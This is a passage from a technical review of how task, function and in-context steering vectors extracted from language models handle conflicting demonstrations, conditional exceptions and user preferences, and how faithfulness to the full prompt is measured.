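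However, the demonstrations don't have to show the right rule for this. In an exploratory test, query states from prompts that just repeated each input often worked about as well as the originals. The query state may indicate only the general kind of material, while the key states distinguish clear examples from ambiguous ones. When the researchers swapped the key states of the clear and ambiguous examples, the preference for clear ones disappeared, which fits this reading.

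In all these prompts, one rule fits every example, because "put" is the past tense of "put". The results therefore don't show what happens when an example contradicts the others.

### Several tasks in one prompt

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples that do conflict. (This is a different paper from the one on the Task Operator.) They used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, and most of their prompts mixed three or four tasks with 20 examples each, in random order.

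One prompt contained sums with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B gave the four right answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. An unbiased reading of the examples would have given each about 25%. Llama 3 was generally biased towards digits, and Qwen 1.5 72B towards English words. When the prompt mixed three tasks about countries, GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards naming the capital. On some tasks, such as giving the last letter of a word, all three models assigned almost no probability to the right answer.

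These are properties of the prompted model. If a vector from such a prompt favours digits, it may be reproducing the model's reading faithfully.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues tested whether a model needs training on mixed tasks to be able to mix them. They trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on prompts that each showed a single task, such as copying the second of eight characters. They then tested it on prompts that mixed examples of copying the second character with examples of copying the sixth. The probabilities it gave the two answers roughly followed the ratio of examples, with about 50% for each when the numbers were equal. The large models' biases probably come from their training data, since nothing in the small model's training favored one position over another.

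They also tested unequal mixtures, using Qwen 1.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one mixture of 60 examples, half followed one arithmetic rule and five other rules had 10% each. The larger models matched such proportions more closely than the smaller ones. A rule with 10% of the examples can therefore keep a probability near 10% in a full prompt, though here 10% was six examples rather than a single dissenting one.

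Finally, they looked at task vectors in Llama 3 8B. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors of the separate tasks, roughly where the mixing ratio would put them. They saw this in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, which leaves out any other differences. A more direct test was to blend two single-task vectors,

$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1 - \lambda) v_2$$

and insert the blend into a zero-shot prompt. The model then gave noticeable probability to the answers of both tasks. Compared with a mixed prompt, however, it also gave more probability to irrelevant answers, and the balance between the two tasks followed $\lambda$ less closely. The blend imitates the mixed prompt without reproducing it.

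### Blends as degrees of belief

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give the weights in such a blend a more precise meaning. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources, such as rolls of one of three loaded dice. The hidden state after $t$ tokens was approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

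where $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\theta_k$ is the task vector of source $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the latest token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are not negative and add up to 1. They closely tracked the probability, given the tokens so far, that source $k$ had produced the sequence.

When the researchers chose the weights themselves, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture. In the dice experiment, the mismatch (measured as KL divergence) fell from 0.11 to 0.03. A blend of task vectors can therefore work as a set of probabilities, at least in a small model trained on this kind of data.

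The evidence for a large model is only observational. Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a growing list of statements by one of three fictional personas. The weight on that persona's vector rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128.

In these experiments a single source produces each whole sequence, so the weights express uncertainty about which source it was. This is not the same as the proportion of examples that follow each rule. Suppose nine examples follow rule $a$ and one follows rule $b$. A reader might assume that one rule lies behind the whole prompt and that each example has a 10% chance of being an error that happens to follow the other rule. If both rules were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of $a$ are

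$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.1^9 \times 0.9} = 9^8 \approx 43 \text{ million to } 1$$

and the weight on $b$ should be practically zero. A reader who assumes that each example comes from a separate person, nine of whom follow $a$ and one $b$, should keep it at 0.1. The examples alone don't show which assumption the demonstrator had in mind. A vector without any trace of $b$ could be a faithful record of the first reading.

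### Nine examples against one

Suppose the model makes the second assumption, and the prompt contains nine French translations and one Spanish one. Write $a$ for the vector of the French task and $b$ for the vector of the Spanish task. If each example counts equally, the extracted vector is

$$v = 0.9a + 0.1b$$

For the query "house", the full prompt might give "maison" a probability of 85% and "casa" 9%. Suppose the vector gives the same probabilities, and other words have a similar split between French and Spanish. A program that always chooses the most likely answer will then produce no Spanish in a hundred queries, even though both the prompt and the vector kept it as an alternative. If the program sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, about nine of the hundred would be Spanish. When a program always chooses the most likely answer, the absence of minority answers is therefore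 not evidence that the vector lost them.

The example also assumes that a weight of 0.1 in the vector leads to a probability of about 10%, which needn't be true. A language model turns its final state into a score for each token and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those scores. Suppose that the scores depend linearly on the injected vector, that $a$ alone puts "maison" ahead of "casa" by $D$, and that $b$ alone puts it behind by $D$. The blend then puts it ahead by $0.9D - 0.1D = 0.8D$, so that

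$$\frac{P(\text{casa})}{P(\text{maison})} = e^{-0.8D}$$

If $D = 5$, the ratio is about 0.018, and "casa" gets less than 2%. The minority rule loses most of its share of the probability even though its share of the vector is unchanged. A real model's later layers are more complicated, and the later layers Yan and colleagues studied learned to convert a blend into roughly the right mixture. But this calculation may help explain why the blends of Xiong, Cai and colleagues followed the mixing ratio less closely than the full prompts did.

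A single example that contradicts the others can also have far more than a tenth of the total influence. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this with two kinds of problem that four small Qwen3 and Llama 3 models could solve only from demonstrations. One was to infer a hidden arithmetic operation from worked examples, and the other was to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat".

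Changing one demonstration so that it followed a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still dropped when seven of eight examples followed the original rule. On the arithmetic problems, 81% of the answers that turned from right to wrong in Qwen3 4B followed the altered example's rule, as did 71% in Llama 3.2 3B, so most of the new errors came from applying that rule correctly rather than from confusion.

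Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states and found that both rules were present in the early and middle layers, but a preference between them appeared only in late layers. In one published case where they asked the model to name the operation, the last layer they decoded gave the majority rule 39% and the minority rule 22%. Without the altered example, the figures were 53% and 0%.

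The effect also depended on the altered example's position, which should be irrelevant in these tasks. Some heads in the early and middle layers attended strongly to certain positions and were sensitive to changes there. Disabling five to ten of these heads improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, but by at most 2% in Qwen3 4B.

Jiao and colleagues didn't extract any vectors, but their results show that $0.9a + 0.1b$ is not a safe guess at what the prompted model has inferred. In some prompts, $0.6a + 0.4b$ may be closer. A vector that gave the dissenting example exactly one tenth of the weight would then weight the examples more equally than the model does, and so represent the model less faithfully.

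### Dissent that disappears before extraction

The formula $0.9a + 0.1b$ can also arise from averaging the vectors of 100 source prompts, 90 with only French translations and 10 with only Spanish ones. The prompted model would have answered the Spanish prompts in Spanish, with little doubt, but the model with the averaged vector will nearly always answer in French, so the loss comes from averaging. When each prompt instead contains nine French examples and one Spanish one, the prompted model also answers mostly in French, and the average is a reasonable summary of every prompt.

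Someone who sees only the final vector can't tell these cases apart. The vectors of individual prompts would show the difference, because they would form two groups in the first case and one in the second.

Selecting prompts by their answers can remove the minority altogether. If the answer key were French and the model followed the ten Spanish prompts properly, all ten would fail Todd and colleagues' filter for correct answers. The average of the remaining 90 would be $a$, and changing the injection layer or strength could not recover $b$.

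When each prompt contains both languages, the filter has a subtler effect. Suppose the Spanish example has a weight of 0.1 in 80 prompts and 0.5 in the other 20, perhaps because of its position. Its average weight is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$$

If the model answers in Spanish on the 20 prompts where that example has more influence, the filter discards them, and the average falls to 0.10. Every remaining prompt still contains a Spanish example, so a check of the source data would not reveal the problem. The results of Jiao and colleagues suggest that this could happen in practice. In the two models above, most of the answers that changed because of their altered examples followed the altered rule, and a correctness filter would remove the prompts that produced those answers.

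If the Spanish word is a copying error, removing its influence gives a better French vector. Jiao and colleagues treated every altered example as an error. Removing the tenth example's influence is harder to defend if that example comes from a person who wants something different. The numbers are the same in both cases, so an experimenter can distinguish them only by knowing where the examples came from.

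### Exceptions that depend on the input

An exception can't survive as a small probability. Suppose nine examples translate ordinary words into French and a tenth is "dog → dog", because the demonstrator wants to leave the names of animals in English. The model should then copy "horse" every time and never copy "bread". Write $a$ for translation and $b$ for copying. The change that the model needs for a query $x$ is

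$$\Delta(x) = \big(1 - g(x)\big)\,a + g(x)\,b$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 for animals and 0 for everything else. A fixed blend replaces $g(x)$ with a constant such as 0.1. It makes copying slightly more likely for "horse" and "bread" alike, and contains nothing about animals. If a tenth of the test words are animals, always translating gives an accuracy of 90%, while every exception is wrong.

However, a vector doesn't have to be a blend of $a$ and $b$. "Put → put" is an exception to the usual pattern of English verbs, but a past-tense vector can handle it because the vector only has to indicate the task, and later layers already encode the past tense of each verb. If an exception exists only in the demonstrations, later layers can't supply it, so the vector can handle it only if the extracted state encodes the whole rule, including its condition.

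Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, provide some evidence on how a prompted model applies a rule of this kind. Their standard prompt gives the rule that the output should be "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, followed by eight demonstrations and a new number. They copied the hidden state at the last position from one such prompt to another, one layer at a time, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3 8B.

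Gemma 3 4B first evaluates the condition at the position of the number, around layers 14 and 15 of 34. By layers 21 and 22, the result has reached the last position. Copying the state there from a prompt with a small number changed the answer from "dog" to "cat" almost every time. Copying it from a prompt with a large number but the opposite rule ("cat" for large numbers) did not change the answer. The state at this depth therefore carries whether the condition holds, but not which animal goes with it. From layer 23, the copied state carried the answer word itself.

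The researchers repeated the experiment in six languages, and the middle-layer result met their criteria in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. They analysed only items for which the model had answered all the prompts correctly, so misreading the rule does not explain the result.

Neither state looks promising as a task vector. The earlier one would carry "the condition holds" for whatever number was in the source prompt, and the later one would carry "dog". In the experiment, the model could get the rest of the task from the receiving prompt, which still contained the rule and the demonstrations, but a zero-shot prompt would contain neither. This is an inference, since Thavarasa and Sukumar don't report injecting these states into zero-shot prompts, and another layer or position might hold more of the rule.

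Function vectors may be no better at capturing an exception, even though their heads select among the examples. To capture one, the selection would have to depend on the query, so that "dog → dog" received most of the attention when the query was "horse" and little when it was "bread". On most of Wang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, however, the selection depended more on the demonstrations than on the query. Even if the heads did select by query, averaging their outputs over source prompts with different queries would blur the difference between the two cases.

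No published test appears to measure whether an extracted vector preserves an exception that applies only to certain inputs. The closest is the two-way letter-case task, on which task vectors did poorly and where the correct operation also depends on the query. But that task's two branches are equally common, so neither is a rare exception.

Studies of prompted models can help separate errors in reading the demonstrations from errors introduced by extracting a vector. In the benchmark from *When Context Misleads* (2026), all the demonstrations follow an artificial rule, but the query calls for the real-world answer. Its main score is the number of real-world answers divided by the number of answers that follow either rule, so unrelated mistakes don't count as following the demonstrations. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tests how models apply documented exceptions to professional rules. Models missed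 an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and applied one wrongly in 1.3%. Prompted models can therefore be expected to miss some exceptions even before a vector is extracted.

A direct test would use a rule with an exception that the model reliably follows when prompted, and would score the vector separately on exceptions and ordinary inputs. It would also have to vary the dummy query in the source prompt, because the copied state may hold only the branch of the rule that applies to that query, as may have happened in the letter-case task.

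## Vectors made from a user's preferences

We can easily score whether a vector keeps a rule like "leave the names of animals in English", because every word has one right output. A user's preferences are harder to check, because many different replies would satisfy someone who wants short answers, formal language or the proof before the intuition.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI replies to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the same three replies to each question and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the questions, at least two replies each had the support of at least two people. But participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the questions would still have reached that threshold. The result therefore shows that participants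 found most replies acceptable, but not that they agreed on which ones. A test that allows only one right reply per question would mark many acceptable replies wrong.

Researchers often ask people to choose between two replies. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when people choose differently, the cause may be a lasting difference between them, ties that the format hid, or both. A user who picks the longer of two equally good replies hasn't expressed a preference for length. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), observing the same person repeatedly helps separate disagreement between people from change within one person.

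Examples of a user's preferences also contain information about the topic. If all of a user's favourite replies are about tax law, a vector made from them may encode "tax" as well as "formal and precise". Preferences can also conflict or depend on context.

### In-context vectors for style and safety

In 2024, Brumley and colleagues compared the in-context vectors of Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou with function vectors, mainly in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Function vectors did better on all four one-word tasks. When capitalising a word, for example, the model scored 29% without a vector, 97% with a function vector and 67% with an in-context vector. The in-context vector's score depended heavily on how the researchers laid out its source pairs, and it fell to 26% with another layout.

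The order was reversed on two behavioural tasks, detoxifying a sentence and turning a negative review into a positive one. These are the results with source pairs in a question-and-answer format:

| Share of outputs | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged as unsafe | 67% | 41% | 96% |
| Positive in sentiment | 24% | 15% | 87% |

The in-context vectors' scores overstate how well the vectors worked. An output counted as detoxified if a classifier didn't flag it, even if it lost the original sentence's meaning. One vector made the model respond to a toxic sentence with only repeated answer labels, which are not toxic but don't preserve the meaning. Brumley and colleagues excluded the most repetitive outputs from the scores, so the 96% covers only the rest. When they used plain sentence pairs, as Liu and colleagues had done, the text became more fluent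 but the vectors had less effect.

The function vectors did poorly partly because of where the researchers injected them. Moving the injection from a third of the way up the network to the middle raised the average behavioural score by 10%, and injecting at two middle layers raised it by up to 21%. The vectors therefore held some information about the behaviour that the standard injection didn't use.

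Brumley and colleagues compared both kinds of vector with a model given no demonstrations. This shows how strongly each vector changes the output, but not how much of the demonstrations' effect it loses.

### Thirty-six writing preferences

Some style preferences are much easier to put in a vector than others. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 of them in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they instructed the model to answer questions with and without the preferred trait, then took the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of answers.

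Vectors for bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions worked well in both models. Vectors for rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the weakest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a vector works best for traits that affect the whole text evenly. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, while the vector pushes every token in the same way.

The rhyme seems to have been lost in the vector or its injection. The instructed model could evidently write in rhyme at least some of the time, because the researchers kept a source answer only if a judge model scored it above 50 out of 100 for the trait.

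Many vectors also had a different effect when the task changed from answering questions to writing summaries and emails. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers used a different judge and scale for the new tasks. Combining preferences caused clearer losses, which matters for personalisation because most people have more than one preference. With two vectors at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method of combination. With four, most methods produced either none of the traits or their opposites.

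### A direction from a user's feedback

Subbiah and colleagues knew which trait each vector was for. An assistant usually has to infer what a user wants from remarks such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, turn such remarks into a vector. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who expressed function vectors as weighted sums of examples.)

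For each past conversation $s$, the method takes the model's hidden state during its first reply and its hidden state during a reply after the user's feedback. It subtracts the first from the second and averages the differences over all $S$ conversations:

$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_s^{\text{revised}} - h_s^{\text{first}}\big)$$

The revised reply can be the one after the user's first remark or the last one in the conversation. The hidden state can come from the reply's first token or be an average over all its tokens. The model then answers a new question without the old conversations in its context, while the method adds $\alpha v_u$ to the residual stream at one layer.

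This vector comes from a history of interactions rather than demonstrations of a task, so it isn't strictly a task vector, function vector or in-context vector. It is closely related, though, because a first reply and its revision form a pair much like a toxic sentence and its civil rewrite, and the vector is also meant to replace text in the prompt. The same is true of the other vectors from user histories described below.

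Wang and colleagues assume that feedback improves the next reply on average, and that a user's preferences recur while topics and one-off corrections vary. Averaging should then weaken everything except the preferences. The vector also depends on the model's first replies. If the model already writes as formally as a user likes, the user won't ask for formality, and the vector won't include that preference. If a user has often asked for shorter replies, the vector pushes the model towards brevity even on a question it would have answered briefly anyway.

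### Forty simulated users

Wang and colleagues first tried the method on PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user reveals a preference and, after a long unrelated conversation, the model must answer a question in line with that preference. The vector raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.6% when the model chose among answers and from 68.8% to 76.4% when it wrote its own. Because the preference stayed in the prompt, the test shows that a vector can strengthen the effect of a preference the model can still read, but it doesn't show that a vector can replace the text.

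The main experiment did remove the history. Wang and colleagues built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles, which describe careers but not how people like their questions answered. A language model played each user in 60 four-round conversations about trending topics. The assistant, either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B, did not see the profile. The researchers made a vector for each user and tested it on ten new topics.

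DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, acted as the judge. It received the user's profile and compared pairs of replies without knowing which had used a vector. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of $D$ points corresponds to an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. These are the main results:

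| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a vector | 1364 | 1342 |
| Rating with the best kind of vector | 1605 | 1592 |
| Lead of a user's own vector over other users' vectors | 32 to 72 | 37 to 105 |
| Largest lead of a vector over the same vector reversed | 240 | 282 |

The best vectors came from averaging over all the tokens in the last reply of each conversation. They scored about 240 to 250 points above the plain model, which corresponds to an expected score of about 80% against it. All the other versions also beat the plain model, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular setting. Because the topics were new, the vectors must carry more than the subjects of the old conversations.

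### Is the vector specific to the user?

A vector could please the judge without containing anything about a particular user. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part $c$ that all users share and a part $p_u$ that belongs to user $u$:

$$v_u = c + p_u$$

The shared part might be a general change from a first draft to a revised answer, such as more detail. It might also reflect the reply's position in the conversation, since revised replies always come later than first ones.

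Wang and colleagues tested for this by giving each of five users the vectors of five other users. A user's own vector did better on average in every configuration, for both models. This lead can't come from $c$, which is the same in all the vectors, so the vectors do contain something specific to the user.

However, the lead is modest. Even the highest figure for Qwen3-8B, 72 points, corresponds to an expected score of only 60%. If the ratings from the two experiments are comparable, another user's vector would give at least 70% of the improvement from the user's own vector in Qwen3-8B, and at least 58% in Qwen3-32B. These estimates are rough because the control involved only five of the 40 users, but they suggest that most of the improvement comes from something the users have in common.

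Reversing the vector produced a much larger difference, which Wang and colleagues also count as evidence for a user-specific direction. This is weaker evidence than the swap between users, because $v_u$ and $-v_u$ differ by $2(c + p_u)$, which includes the shared part $c$. If $c$ made replies more detailed and the judge favored detail, replies produced with the reversed vector would lose even if $p_u$ were zero. The reversal does show that the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction.

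Reply length could be part of $c$. Wang and colleagues say their evaluation controls for it, but they don't report a separate result for replies of equal length.

### What simulated users can't show

The profiles contained no preferences about replies, so the language model generated them from facts such as a person's job. If the model associated engineers with a liking for bullet points, it would generate requests for them when simulating an engineer, and a judge with the same profile might well make the same association. In that case, the experiment shows that the vector passes a consistent stereotype from one model to another, but not that real engineers would be more satisfied.

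Simulated users are also probably more consistent than people. All 60 conversations are based on the same profile, so a preference is more likely to recur. Real users change their minds, ask for things they later regret, and behave differently at work and at home.

Averaging causes a particular problem when preferences depend on the situation. Take a user who wants brief casual replies and thorough medical ones. Suppose that 45 of the 60 conversations are casual and move the hidden state by $-1$ along a length direction, while 15 are medical and move it by $+1$. The average is

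$$\frac{45 \times (-1) + 15 \times 1}{60} = -0.5$$

This vector will make the model shorten its medical replies too, even though the user always asked for longer ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector can't switch between conflicting preferences depending on the task.

They also didn't test the model with the old conversations in its prompt, so the results don't show how much of the history the vector loses.

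### Separating taste from topic

Topics are a bigger problem when the history consists of texts the user has written, such as film reviews. Contrastive Activation Steering has the model write a neutral text on the same subject as each of the user's texts. It then subtracts the neutral text's hidden states from those of the user's text, which should largely cancel the subject. Context Steering runs the model with and without the user's texts and amplifies the difference in its scores for the next token.

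Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, argue that both methods still use too much material that has nothing to do with the user's taste, such as stock phrases. They score each token $y_t$ in a text by how much the user's other texts help the model predict it:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{other texts}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{no texts})$$

For reviews, the method keeps a token if $\Delta_t$ is at least 1, which means that the other texts made it at least 2.7 times as likely. If the other texts raise the probability of "gem" from 1% to 4%, $\Delta_t$ is about 1.4 and the word stays. A language model turns the remaining tokens into a short description of the user's style, which either of the two older methods can then use.

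The score removes phrases that everyone uses, but it doesn't fully separate taste from topic, because it picks out whatever recurs in a user's texts, including subjects. If someone mostly reviews horror films, their other reviews will make "vampire" more likely, and the word will pass the test just as "gem" does.

Zhao and colleagues tested SteerX on film and television reviews from Amazon and posts from Reddit by 100 very active users. Their main measure, METEOR, compares the generated text with what the user wrote. For reviews, Qwen3-8B scored 0.191 without any history and 0.209 with two of the user's earlier texts in its prompt. Context Steering raised this to 0.217, and adding SteerX raised it to 0.224. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from putting the texts in the prompt, and they stayed there when steering was added. Context Steering changes token scores rather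 than hidden states, so the best result involves no extracted vector. Contrastive Activation Steering does use an extracted vector, and adding SteerX to it raised the score from 0.210 to 0.214 in Qwen3-8B but slightly lowered it in Qwen3-14B.

Overlap with the user's own text is a doubtful measure of taste. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, the generated review ends by telling readers not to let the previews fool them and calls the film "five-star". The prompt already contained the user's rating of 5.0 and the title of the user's review, which includes the phrase about previews, so the model could have produced both without learning anything about the user.

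### A new vector for each request

Another way to handle varying preferences is to keep many vectors for each user and select a few for each request. *Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes one or more vectors from each item in a user's history. It then finds the items most similar to a new request and combines their vectors, giving more weight to the closest ones. It extracts and injects separate vectors for the attention heads and for the small network that follows them.

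The table compares this selection with a plain average of a user's vectors, before the separate injection. ROUGE-1 measures the share of words that a generated text has in common with the user's own. In the last task, the model must call the right web function for a user.

| Method | Headlines (ROUGE-1) | Abstracts (ROUGE-1) | Web functions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt with past examples | 0.167 | 0.377 | 84.2% |
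| Plain average of vectors | 0.174 | 0.395 | 84.6% |
| Vectors selected for the request | 0.177 | 0.398 | 85.4% |

The plain average provides 70% of the gain over the prompt for headlines, 83% for abstracts, and a third for web functions. This makes sense if an author's style varies little between abstracts, while the right function depends on the user's request. The differences are small, so they support this explanation only weakly.

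A year later, *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described a revised version of the method that keeps retrieved examples in the prompt. Its results therefore show what a vector adds to the text but not what would be lost if the text were removed, so it would be wrong to conclude that the vectors carry more than the prompt does.

The revised version also makes the vectors more carefully. It runs the model twice on the same past request and recorded reply, once after related texts by the user and once after texts by other people. Because the reply is the same in both runs, it can't cause the difference between them. The topic still can, since the user's texts are related to the request and the other people's texts are a random sample. Du and colleagues concede that topic, length and factual content may affect the difference. Texts by other people on the same subject would be a better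 control.

### Users whom the majority vote predicts badly

All of these methods make separate vectors for each person. A developer with little data on each user might pool the feedback and make one vector for everyone, which would be worst for people with unusual preferences.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that studied two-way tasks) defines a minority user as someone whose choices between two replies match the majority's less than 50% of the time. In one dataset of eight simulated users, the match ranged from 33% to 93%. For the user at 33%, picking the reply the majority rejected would be right 67% of the time.

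Dong and colleagues studied reward models, which predict how much a person will like a reply, rather than vectors. A single model trained on everyone's choices failed to capture the preferences of a user in the minority. A separate model for each user captured them but needed a lot of data. A third kind, which combined shared training with a code for each user, had the best average accuracy but only partly captured the minority user's preferences.

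The same thing can happen to a pooled vector. Suppose that seven of eight users want longer replies, with preference vectors of $+1$ along a length direction, and the eighth wants shorter ones, at $-1$. The pooled vector is

$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1)}{8} = 0.75$$

The seven users in the majority get most of the change they want, but the eighth gets a change in the wrong direction and would be better off with no vector. The same averaging weakens a dissenting example in a set of demonstrations, but here it affects a person. Injecting the vector more strongly would help the seven and make things worse for the eighth.

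*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) pools feedback on simulated driving and robot tasks without averaging away the disagreement. The method represents each recorded behaviour as a vector and, for every choice in the crowd's feedback, subtracts the rejected behaviour from the preferred one. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. If half the crowd wants fast driving and half wants slow driving, the differences average to zero but vary widely, so the analysis can find the direction without knowing who made which choice.

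An in-context vector keeps only one end of such a direction. Kalra and colleagues keep both, because people may want opposite things. A new user answers a few comparisons, and each direction gets a weight according to how well it predicts the answers. If "fast" gives each of the user's choices a probability of 0.8 and "slow" gives it 0.2, "fast" gets four times the weight of "slow". They report that the method also works for new users whose preferences lie outside the range of the original data.

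A method that keeps only the leading directions could still drop a preference that only a few people have, because such a preference adds little to the total variation. It is also unclear whether the approach would work for extracted vectors, because these experiments didn't involve language models.

None of these studies tests whether a pooled vector serves minority users worse than a full prompt does. Such a test would have to specify what the prompt contains, because a minority user's preference can be lost even without a vector. If the prompt mixes everyone's examples without names, the model may follow the majority. If it contains the user's own examples, the model has the information it needs, but a weak model may still fail to use it. When Dong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, a user's three most relevant past choices, it predicted the next choice little better than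 chance.

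## Comparing the vector's predictions with those of the full prompt

Testing whether a pooled vector serves minority users worse than a full prompt requires a measure of how far the two differ. Accuracy isn't suitable. In one benchmark that Kwon and colleagues used, the model has to classify sentences as subjective or objective. With 30 demonstrations in its prompt, Llama 2 7B was right 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. With vectors from I2CL, a method that tunes the strength of its injections on correct answers, it was right 82% of the time. Those vectors are more useful than the demonstrations, but they can't be faithfully copying the demonstrations' effect, because the two versions of the model must disagree on at least 27% of the sentences.

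Kwon and colleagues propose comparing the two models' probabilities instead.

### The divergence between two predictions

Their tasks are classifications, in which every answer is one of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. For each query, they take the probabilities that the model gives to the labels as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1. (If a label has several tokens, they use the first.) Let $P$ be the result with the demonstrations in the prompt and $Q$ the result with the vector. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

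$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the labels. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The measure, called $d_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ for "next-token probability", is the average over queries $x$:

$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the prompted model gives a review 90% for "positive" and 10% for "negative", and the model with the vector gives it 60% and 40%. Both answer "positive", so accuracy treats them alike. The divergence is

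$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

A second vector that gave "positive" 85% would have a divergence of only 0.011.

The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. If the vector pushes "positive" up to 99.9%, the divergence is 0.37, but swapping the two distributions would make it 0.10. The order that Kwon and colleagues chose heavily penalises a vector for giving almost no probability to an answer that has some probability under the full prompt. This is useful for minority cases, such as one Spanish translation among nine French ones.

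Divergence isn't stricter than accuracy in every respect. If the prompted model gives "positive" 51% and the model with the vector gives it 49%, their answers differ, yet the divergence is below 0.001. It therefore makes sense to also report the share of queries on which the answers agree.

The prompted model is the standard, so nobody has to supply correct answers for the test queries. This is useful for things like a user's preferences.

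### Divergence and accuracy

Kwon and colleagues checked whether low divergence goes with high accuracy. They tested four extraction methods: task vectors, function vectors, I2CL and state vectors (which collect attention outputs at the separators between inputs and outputs). They used four benchmarks (news topics, encyclopedia categories and two sets of film reviews) and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each combination, they drew 30 demonstrations at random, measured divergence and accuracy, and repeated this 20 times.

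Lower divergence went with higher accuracy in every combination of task and model. Most of the correlations were above 0.6 in size, which is a solid link, but at 0.6 one quantity accounts for only 36% of the variation in the other.

It is also about what one would expect, because with 30 demonstrations both models were right on 85 to 98% of the queries in these four benchmarks, so a vector that imitated them closely would nearly always be right too. The check was therefore easiest to pass on the tasks where faithfulness and accuracy hardly differ. It would be more interesting to run it on tasks like the subjective sentences, where the prompted Llama 2 7B does badly, because a faithful vector should have a low divergence and a poor score there.

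But the measure can be used to assess faithfulness even without this correlation, although Kwon and colleagues present it as a proxy for performance.

### Linear Task Vector

They then designed an extraction method to make the divergence small. It works on the hidden state at the last position after the final layer, just before the model turns that state into probabilities. This state is $h_0(x)$ without demonstrations and $h_Z(x)$ with them. Adding the difference $h_Z(x) - h_0(x)$ to $h_0(x)$ would give exactly $h_Z(x)$, so the divergence would be zero. For a new query, $h_Z(x)$ is unknown unless the model processes the demonstrations again, so the method uses $h_0(x)$ to predict the difference.

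To learn how, it runs the model on 256 queries with and without the demonstrations. The states without demonstrations form the columns of a matrix $H$, and the changes caused by the demonstrations form the columns of $Y$. The method then looks for a matrix $W$ that turns the first into the second:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W\ \|Y - WH\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = YH^\top\big(HH^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries. The penalty is necessary because $W$ has almost 17 million entries in Llama 3.1 8B and there are only 256 queries to fit them. For a new query, the method adds

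$$v(x) = W^* h_0(x)$$

So despite its name, the Linear Task Vector is a different vector for every query. A little algebra on the solution shows where each one comes from:

$$v(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{256} k_j(x)\,\big(h_Z(x_j) - h_0(x_j)\big)$$

Each vector is a weighted sum of the 256 recorded changes. The weights are the entries of $k(x) = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top h_0(x)$, so they depend on how the new query's state relates to the recorded ones. If the demonstrations contain an exception that applies to 5% of queries, about 13 of the 256 recorded changes reflect it, and a new exceptional query can give most of the weight to those changes if its state resembles theirs. If none of the 256 queries falls under the exception, the sum contains no change that reflects it.

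Minimising the squared error is only a stand-in for minimising the divergence. Kwon and colleagues justify it by proving that

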